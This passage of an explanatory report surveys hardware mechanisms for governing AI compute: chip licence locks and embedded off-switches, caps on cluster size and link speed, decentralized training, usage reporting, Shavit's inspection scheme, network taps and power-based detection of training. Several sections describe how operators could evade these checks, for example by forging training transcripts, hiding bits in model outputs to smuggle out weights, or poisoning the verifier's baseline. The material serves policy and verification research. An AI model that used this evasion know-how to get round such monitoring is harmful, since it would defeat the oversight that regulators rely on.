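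The embedded off-switch in his 2025 paper is the stronger lock. It replaces the single guard with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block generates its own random numbers, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also does a simple job the chip needs, such as steering a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. A block without a licence stops doing its job, and the computation that depends on it goes wrong.

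Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In most computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the embedded blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to disable most of them, one by one, without damaging the ordinary circuits alongside.

That argument is convincing for physical alterations, but it doesn't apply to a design flaw that all the blocks share, because ten thousand blocks with the same flaw may be no safer than one. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use signature methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break. Others would share a secret key with the issuer, who would use it to answer the block's random numbers. A simpler kind would use no cryptography and hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly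 licence would have to include a different selection of 50 of them. About 100 licences could reveal up to half of the secret, so this kind is a backup with a limited life.

The blocks with secrets inside them would not work for a global switch. If every chip held the same secret, anyone who extracted it from one chip could authorize all the others, but if each chip held a different secret, the issuer would have to prepare a separate licence for each. A global switch would have to rely on different kinds of public-key signature for variety, perhaps with each of the three bodies signing every weekly message in several ways. This would protect the switch against a breakthrough in breaking one kind of signature, but not against one that affected them all.

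So far the embedded off-switch is only a design. Its blocks would have to be extremely reliable, since a fault in one could stop a chip whose owner had a valid licence.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security mostly protects a user's secrets from other people, but the person most likely to attack a licence lock is the chip's owner, who keeps the chip in a private building and may have years to study it. Manufacturers don't usually design commercial chips to withstand such an attacker, so CNAS wanted the existing technology hardened first.

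How much protection the lock needs depends on who might attack it. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three levels of attacker from CNAS's report: owners who would spend little and be very afraid of discovery, owners who would spend a great deal but still want to keep it secret, and a few, most plausibly governments, who would spend heavily and not care who found out. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly against the middle level, a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and regards defending against an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal. He also set out to prevent people from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, since someone who worked for months to unlock a single chip would gain very little.

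O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which no relevant attacker could defeat, from tamper-resistant hardware, which costs more to defeat than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly that an attack has taken place, but does not prevent it. It is easier to build than tamper-proof hardware, and CNAS considers it enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. The embedded blocks are tamper-resistant because they multiply the number of delicate alterations an attacker would have to make.

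Evidence of tampering deters only an owner who fears the consequences. While every chip is running, a company gains little by unlocking its own, since it could have had a licence anyway. Once licences expire in a worldwide pause, the few chips that still work become enormously valuable, and a government that believes its rivals are cheating may stop caring whether inspectors find out that it has tampered with its chips. A lock for a global switch should therefore probably meet the highest standard, even though owners might have no motive to attack it for years.

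Hardware can also react to an attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip, its memory and a supervising processor inside an enclosure with sensors. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the hardware would erase its secret keys, and it could also burn many microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Erasing keys would do little to protect a lock that holds no secrets, such as the one in a global switch, so that kind of lock would need the fuses.

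An enclosure around an AI chip is harder to build than one around a bank card. The chip consumes hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through a barrier designed to let nothing in. A sealed enclosure also makes it harder for technicians to repair and replace parts.

False alarms would be common in a large cluster even if they were rare on any one chip. If each chip averaged one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have 200 a year. This would be a nuisance if an alarm only paused the chip, but if it destroyed the chip, the owner would lose 1% of the cluster every year.

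A destructive response could also let someone permanently ruin a rival's chips by triggering it remotely. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response system separate from the supervising processor.

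## Caps on cluster size and interconnect speed

Licences for single chips can't show whether the chips are working together on a large training run. Several proposals therefore restrict the fast connections that such a run needs, while letting every chip run at full speed. RAND, which also proposed Offline Licensing, proposed one of these, called Fixed Set, in 2024.

### The Fixed Set and its relatives

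O'Gara and colleagues describe the Fixed Set, in which a supplier would assemble AI chips into a pod and authorize each chip in advance to make fast connections only with others in the same pod. Connections outside the pod would be very slow. An owner could buy many pods but couldn't easily combine them into one large cluster.

A root of trust, a protected circuit that checks identities and software, would enforce the arrangement. The chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. Because the authorization comes with the pod, nobody has to renew it and nobody can stop the chips by withholding it. But chips in large clusters break down fairly often, so the pod would have to accept genuine replacements and reject chips the owner was trying to add. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how it could do this securely.

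Another proposal is an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect to one another. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved project. If the regulator later lowered it, the chips would cut back their own connections. By lowering every cap to a few chips, the regulator could halt large training runs without stopping smaller jobs.

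O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting how many chips each chip may communicate with, but this would not cap cluster size, because chips can pass data along a chain. In one common method of combining results, the chips form a ring and each exchanges data only with its two neighbours, so a ring of 100,000 chips would satisfy a limit of two. A cap on cluster size has to count every chip that the data can reach, but a single chip or network switch can usually detect only the devices next to it.

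Management software can map the whole cluster, but the owner controls that software. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything an AI chip sends to other chips. Only chips with the right key could read the data, so whoever distributed the keys would decide which chips could work together. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, though the direct links between chips would probably need their own. Developers might welcome the encryption because it would also make their models harder to steal.

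A cap on bandwidth alone applies regardless of which chips are connected, or how many. It needs no new circuits in the chips, because a data centre can fit slower network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking the equipment with inspectors and security cameras, and perhaps putting each group of chips inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that would block radio signals from a hidden transmitter. Governments could relax the cap by changing the equipment if large training runs became safe, but a government that abandoned the agreement could remove the cap just as easily.

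Slowing every link would also hurt ordinary users, because a large model may not fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and, at its usual precision, is too big for a server with eight H100s. The Fixed Set therefore keeps the links inside a pod fast.

Verifiable cluster configuration would have the chips or network equipment produce evidence of which devices were connected during a training run, but would not restrict anything by itself. Without such evidence, a developer could accurately report the work of 10,000 chips but omit another 10,000 that took part. An auditor with a complete list of connected devices would notice the omission, but the list would not prove what the chips ran.

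O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner may be able to defeat a cap on 20,000 chips by compromising just a few devices that carry combined results between supposedly separate clusters. All the caps share this weakness, but licences don't, because an owner would have to unlock all 20,000 chips to defeat a licence lock.

### What a size cap does to a training run

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and its utilization, the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a utilization of 40% does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This gives the following training times:

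| Chips working together | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6 years | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A cap of 10,000 chips would delay a run of 10^26 operations by less than a year. A cap of 1,000 chips would make the same run pointless, since the chips and methods would be obsolete before it finished. That cap would still allow a run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

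Faster chips would loosen any cap that counted chips. If a later generation were ten times as fast, 1,000 of them could finish the larger run in 290 days. Measuring the cluster's total speed avoids this, although better algorithms would still let developers get more from each operation. The revoked US order of 2023 used total speed to define which large clusters cloud companies had to report. According to Ansari, the requirement applied to clusters with more than 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 chips of the kind in the table would provide that many operations a second. They could reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations for one model, in about a month.

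A size cap also works only if separate clusters can't cooperate. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites tests in which splitting a run among eight groups of chips that seldom communicated wasted the equivalent of a third of the compute. If the losses kept growing at the same rate, which nobody has shown, 100 groups would need about 2.5 times as many operations as a single cluster. A developer who obeyed a 1,000-chip cap would need eight years for the run of 10^26 operations, while one who secretly coordinated 100 groups of 1,000 chips could finish it in about 70 days.

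### What a speed cap does to a training run

When developers divide the data among several copies of a model, the copies have to combine their results after every step. Each copy sends out a set of proposed changes, one for every parameter, and receives the combined set.

The changes to a model with a trillion parameters come to 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. At each step, every copy of the model sends one set of changes and receives another, which moves 4 terabytes. A link that carried a total of 1 gigabyte a second would need 4,000 seconds for this, or a little over an hour. Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds per training step, and if this model took as long, its chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Over a run of 100,000 steps, communication would take almost 13 years.

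However, the copies don't have to combine their results after every step. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each copy trains alone for many steps and then sends only the change in its parameters. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 4,000 seconds average 8 seconds a step, and the 100,000-step run spends nine days on communication.

The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. The original researchers found little loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but their model had only 150 million parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, in which 125 steps between exchanges reduced quality slightly and 500 reduced it more.

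Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. One method made the exchanges 117 times smaller without harming the result, though it was only adjusting an already trained model. A hundredfold reduction on top of DiLoCo would cut the 8 seconds to less than a tenth of a second, and a cap of 1 gigabyte a second would then hardly matter.

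### Training over slow links by 2026

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two groups that might train this way: large companies that spread a run across several of their own sites, and communities that pool their chips over the internet.

The largest community training run with available figures produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and a blockchain-based system scored each participant's contribution. *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about 20, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

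The participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. This made the exchanges more than 146 times smaller. The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%, but it did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Both models are outdated by 2026 standards. According to Import AI, Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

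| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |

The operation counts in the table use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which puts Covenant-72B at about 5 × 10^23, or a two-hundredth of 10^26. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did little to close the gap with leading models.

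AI training runs conducted over the internet have been growing by about 20 times a year, compared with five times for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak.

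Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to hold these projects back, and is optimistic that slow links won't. A large developer trying to get around a cap would already own the chips, so the lag is less reassuring than it looks.

Large companies also have business reasons to improve the same methods, including access to electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that supplying five gigawatts in one place is harder than spreading the demand over several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

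Another reason is reliability. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million would have a failure every 13 seconds, and in conventional training one failed chip can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google, describes a method that divides a cluster into groups that keep working when one of them fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional cluster that could drop its broken parts spent 40% of its time on useful work, while one divided into 16 groups spent 86%. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, or about 0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes, so the run would have complied with a cap of 1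 gigabyte a second.

Researchers continue to study even slower links. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that when communication is scarce, models learn better if each participant sends fewer numbers to more partners.

### A limit that text can pass through

A speed cap can be far lower than 1 gigabyte a second because inference needs little communication between pods. A pod running inference receives and sends text, while a pod used in training has to exchange data about every parameter in the model.

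*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the bandwidth needed for training and for processing users' text, using Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s. In conventional training, each pod would send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that spent all its time reading users' text would receive about 85 kilobytes a second, because each token is about two bytes. Training therefore needs roughly 1.5 million times the bandwidth.

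Most of that margin disappears if the developer uses the newer methods. The paper assumes that pods could exchange results a hundredth as often, with each exchange a hundredth the size. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes a second, only about 150 times as much as inference. The paper suggests a cap of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) in each direction, which would let the text through but make this kind of training about 100 times slower. It presents this cap as an illustration and says further progress is unlikely to close the gap completely.

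Covenant-72B provides a rough check. Each participant's compressed update was about 2 gigabytes. At 125 kilobytes a second, a participant would need more than four hours to send one update and about three and a half days to receive those of 19 others. With all 20 taking part throughout, the run would have needed around 4,700 exchanges and lasted more than 40 years. If a central server had merged the updates and compressed the result to the size of one, the run might have taken a little over two years. But the cap wouldn't have stopped anyone from making a model of this size, because a single pod of 128 chips could do the same number of operations in about 110 days, though it would stop pods from combining their work on something hundreds of times larger.

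A developer could try dividing the model instead of copying it, with the first layers in one pod and the next layers in another. The pods would then pass along intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than a full set of changes but still much larger than the text. In the paper's example, 128 pods under the cap process 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than for Llama.

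A cap this strict would inconvenience honest users. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. The paper therefore suggests a physical switch that restores the fast link periodically, for example once every 48 hours. Images and video are harder to accommodate because they contain far more data than text. Some pods might have to handle only text, and others might need closer supervision.

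The periodic fast link could also carry training results. At Llama's speed, though, a pod would complete nearly 28,000 steps in 48 hours, far more than the 500 that researchers have tried between exchanges. A developer who cheated this way would probably get a much worse model.

### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and inference that these caps depend on. In a common form, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use more compute than the adjustments.

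INTELLECT-2, a decentralized project that Epoch AI describes, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute in total as the machines that adjusted the model. The attempts are text, so they would fit through a link designed for inference. Each machine also works alone, so a cap on cluster size wouldn't restrict it.

The caps would still make reinforcement learning somewhat harder, because the machines need fresh copies of the model as it improves. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which would take six days to send at 125 kilobytes a second. Developers let the machines use a version that is a few updates old, often two to five, but the model could go through many more updates than that in six days. Allowing a fast link every 48 hours would shorten the delay to two days,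 so the regulator might have to choose between convenience for ordinary users and a tighter limit on reinforcement learning.

A model can also generate text for training a different model. The machines that generate it don't need continual updates, and the slow link can carry all their output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most training compute could shift to this kind of work. Limits on link speed would then leave most of the compute unrestricted.

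### The export limit of 2022

The United States has already tried limiting the speed of links, though for export control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both exceeded a threshold for computing performance and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data a second to and from other devices.

Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within weeks, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did AI arithmetic at the same speed but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The limit was easy to enforce because Nvidia built it into the product, but the company also had a strong incentive to stay just below it.

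The rule mainly slowed the links between chips in the same server. Connections between servers were already much slower than 400 gigabytes a second, and the rule neither slowed them further nor limited how many servers a buyer could connect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by reducing the traffic between servers and having the chips calculate while data was in transit.

In October 2023 the department dropped the test for link speed and relied on computing performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much lower computing performance than the H100 but equally fast links. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200, an improved H100 that a later US policy opened to Chinese buyers, is six times as powerful as the H20. The institute considers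 the H200 well suited to large-scale training.

Ansari points out that the export controls give officials no way to stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips, which a cap on cluster size would try to prevent. The failure of the 600-gigabyte limit is therefore only weak evidence against the Fixed Set. The A800's links were about three million times as fast as the proposed limit of 125 kilobytes a second between pods, and no US export rule has slowed the connections between servers to anywhere near that speed.

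## Reporting how much was computed and proving what was computed

A regulator can't tell what chips are doing from a cap on cluster size or link speed, and reinforcement learning has made this harder to guess from the hardware. To stop one kind of work and leave the rest running, the regulator has to know which chips are doing it. Usage reporting is meant to provide this information as a total amount of computation, and workload attestation as evidence about individual jobs.

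### What a total can show

To report usage, a chip or its operator records operations, hours of use or energy and sends the total to the regulator. Suppose two companies each run 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization. The first trains a model with 10^26 operations, which takes 145 days. The second answers customers' questions with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so with the same 10^26 operations the second company could process about 120 trillion tokens in those 145 days. At 1,000 tokens an answer, that is 850 million answers a day, a plausible load for a service with a billion users.

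Both companies would report 10^26 operations and 69 million chip-hours. If their clusters each drew 25 megawatts, they would also both report 87 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In practice, chips often do less arithmetic per hour in inference than in training, so a regulator who knew both the operations and the hours might notice a difference. But a company could obscure the difference by training less efficiently or by doing both kinds of work on the same chips.

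Totals are more useful for ruling things out. A data centre that performed 10^24 operations in a year can't have hosted a run of 10^26 operations that year.

The figures also have to be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the operator's control reads the usage counters in AI chips. An operator could make up the readings, or record them during a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Readings from an electricity meter that belongs to the regulator are harder to fake.

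*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an operator's itemized account of its jobs against metered totals. If the documented jobs should have used 60 gigawatt-hours and the meter recorded 87, inspectors would ask about the other 27. This "compute accounting" needs a good estimate of how much power each job should draw, because an operator could blame the gap on inefficient software. The paper lists that estimate among the open research problems.

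### Shavit's plan for catching a training run

Proving what a chip computed is much harder than reporting how much it computed. Many later designs build on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes how a government could check whether a company or another government had carried out a forbidden training run. The paper offers a design and a list of unsolved problems, but no prototype.

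The chip first proves what it is and which firmware it runs by signing a statement that contains its serial number and a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short code calculated from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the firmware is a version that keeps the required records. The chip has to keep the secret key it signs with hidden from its own owner. A licence does not require this, because the regulator signs it and the chip only checks the signature.

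The firmware then records traces of the work. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, it briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. The moments are random because an owner who could predict them could load an innocent model just before each one. The firmware keeps only a hash of the copy, stored where the owner can't change it. The hash doesn't disclose the model, but it would reveal a later substitution, because only the original copy will match it.

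The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. The transcript includes the data in the order the model received it, the settings, the random numbers used at the start, and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved during training.

Inspectors later pick some of the owner's chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to the matching piece of a model. An owner who can't do this fails the inspection.

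Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would need to examine. If an owner of 100,000 H100s spent a year on a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, at least 4,000 of the chips would have to take part. An inspector who chose a chip at random would have a 4% chance of picking one of these, and that chip would have about a 95% chance of having saved a trace in the past month. Each inspection would therefore have about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. Sixty inspections over the year would leave a 10% chance of missing it.

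Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they take more inspections to find. For the same owner, finding a run of 10^25 operations would take about 770 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of that size worldwide if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows with the stock of chips, and by Epoch AI's count, the equivalent of 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025.

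The inspectors also have to check that the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the run itself, so Shavit proposed repeating only some of the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat ten of them, which takes 1% of the original compute. If the owner had falsified 100 stretches, all ten checks would miss them about 35% of the time, falling to 3% if the owner had falsified 300.

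This arithmetic assumes that a false stretch fails when somebody repeats it. Researchers have constructed false transcripts that passed an early version of the test, which was designed to settle disputes over who owned a model. Shavit's test would face a harder opponent, since a government might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. He suggested making owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the chips will record. An owner might also present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers generated by an agreed formula.

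He found no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors could verify only the rest.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues treat records made by the chip as one of six layers of evidence. They looked at rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and interviewed 18 experts.

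| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of the chip's activity | Severe security problems, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
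| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer espionage | Hard for third parties to confirm |

In their view, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. Using several would help if each was imperfect. If three layers each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, a cheater would escape all three one time in eight. But the failures may well be connected. A government that could intimidate data-centre staff into silence might also get them to tamper with the sensors.

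The layers that rely on people could start soonest, since a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until there is substantial progress on the research problems they list. All six layers would also have to deal with secret data centres, since even a perfect account of the known chips would not cover hidden ones.

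### Taps instead of the chip's own word

A chip's signed records can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret. An owner who extracted the key could sign false records that would look the same as true ones. Physical attacks have compromised the kind of protections that keep such keys secret, and Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited access to a chip could undermine them. He proposed that inspectors look for the damage that most such attacks leave.

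*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a way to verify AI computation without relying on the chip, using only equipment that could be added to existing data centres. It is a working draft by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. He assumes that rival governments will never both trust the same complicated chip, because nobody can prove that a factory left nothing hidden in it.

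Network taps would copy all traffic on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world. A simple device would hash the copy in small pieces and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The operator would receive an exact copy of the verifier's hashes through an optical splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together. The operator could then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device had sent nothing else.

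Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would load the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. There would be at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would repeat the work separately. If they all reached the same verdict, it would be released. Any disagreement would lead to an investigation.

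Repeating AI work takes powerful chips that nobody can fully trust. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the answer the operator recorded. Without that answer, the chip couldn't be rigged to produce a false match, so a small, simple computer could compare the two answers.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen records are all accurate, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is false. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, a thousandth of the work equals the output of 200 chips. At the speeds used earlier, 200 chips would need about 40 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but they could run several copies of a finished model.

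The complete system has not yet been built. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed the device that would sit at the data centre's boundary. Besides hashing the traffic, it would overwrite unused parts of each packet and send packets on a fixed schedule, making it harder to hide messages in the packets or their timing. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. They think a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Many of its parts have precedents, since stock exchanges already tap and time-stamp their network traffic for regulators.

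Taps at the boundary can't detect a secret training run while it stays inside. They are meant to catch the operator taking the results out, and the design depends on guards and inspections to block any other way out. Cankaya would add checks inside the data centre. For example, the verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then request random pieces of that data against a deadline. Filling the working memory of a group of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours.

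### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is a weak test if an honest operator can't reproduce its own results. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A large model involves trillions of such additions, divided among many circuits.

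If an auditor has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator can also hide information in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that current checks would let an operator hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, hidden in ordinary answers to customers. This is their worst case, in which the operator controls all the output and every chip is fully occupied.

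The differences may be avoidable in inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same models repeatedly with two widely used software packages. The results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together, keeps changing during normal operation, so an operator would have to record just one extra number each time the model ran. A few older routines gave different results because they let circuits add their numbers in whatever order the circuits finished.

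The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B, a small language model. An earlier method made chips give the same results at every batch size, but slowed them by about 20%. Recording the batch size barely slows them. The auditor does most of the extra work instead, and Cankaya hasn't yet made his program efficient.

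Training is harder to repeat because each step starts from the result of the last one, and Shavit expected even two honest repetitions to drift apart. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides training into blocks, so that a checker can recompute each one from its recorded starting point without repeating the earlier ones. This keeps errors from building up across blocks. The checker uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records, and accepts recomputed values that are close enough to the recorded ones. The method leaves open how much a dishonest operator could hide within that tolerance.

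A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that requiring exact repetition would be a heavy burden, because a single unpredictable component in the software or data pipeline would prevent it. The commenter added that the extra work would also fall on honest developers, who might move their projects to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that repeatable results were already the norm, at least for inference. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training was harder. When someone else asked about training across several data centres, Cankaya wrote that it probably made sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training were ready.

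### Proving that chips only run inference

A government might let a data centre serve customers as long as it trained no models. The boundary taps could help enforce this. The operator would declare which model it was running, and the auditors would recompute a random sample of its answers. They could also check whether the model's parameters had changed, because training changes them and inference doesn't. Shavit thought inference would be one of the simpler cases for his scheme, since the traces in each chip's memory should always match the declared model.

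A chip's power use also differs between training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power use when the chip updates the model.

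They then tried to disguise training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software still caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it had no examples of the disguise it was tested on. The fourth disguise changed only a small part of the model and mixed these changes with ordinary inference. The software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and an extra test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

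In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to detect training without first seeing examples of it. The software learned the supply current of one H200 when it was idle or running inference, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson hid among inference, typically within three seconds. The AI model used in the tests was tiny, with 168 million parameters.

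The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a 20,000-chip cluster with a probe on every chip would produce a false alarm about every 1.6 seconds. Inspectors could probably ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run involves thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip and could not test this.

A dishonest operator would have a good opportunity to cheat at the start, when the verifier records what permitted work looks like. In one of Kimpson's tests, the verifier set the alarm level using 340 five-second periods of supposedly permitted work. Adding 18 periods (90 seconds) of training stopped the software from detecting one kind of hidden training. False alarms didn't increase, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector's test with openly declared training wouldn't have revealed the problem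 either, because the software still recognised that kind of training.

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter for a whole data centre would be enough. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes more power, and exchanging results, which takes less, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

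In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' software detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. An operator could disguise the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective disguise escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of cases, but in a small experiment, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took 93% more compute. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other programs with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

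Even perfect proof that a data centre runs only inference wouldn't show what the output was for. A developer could send the output to another site and use it for reinforcement learning there. The taps would at least record the text that left the building, and the auditors could ask where it had gone.

### Checking work without reading it

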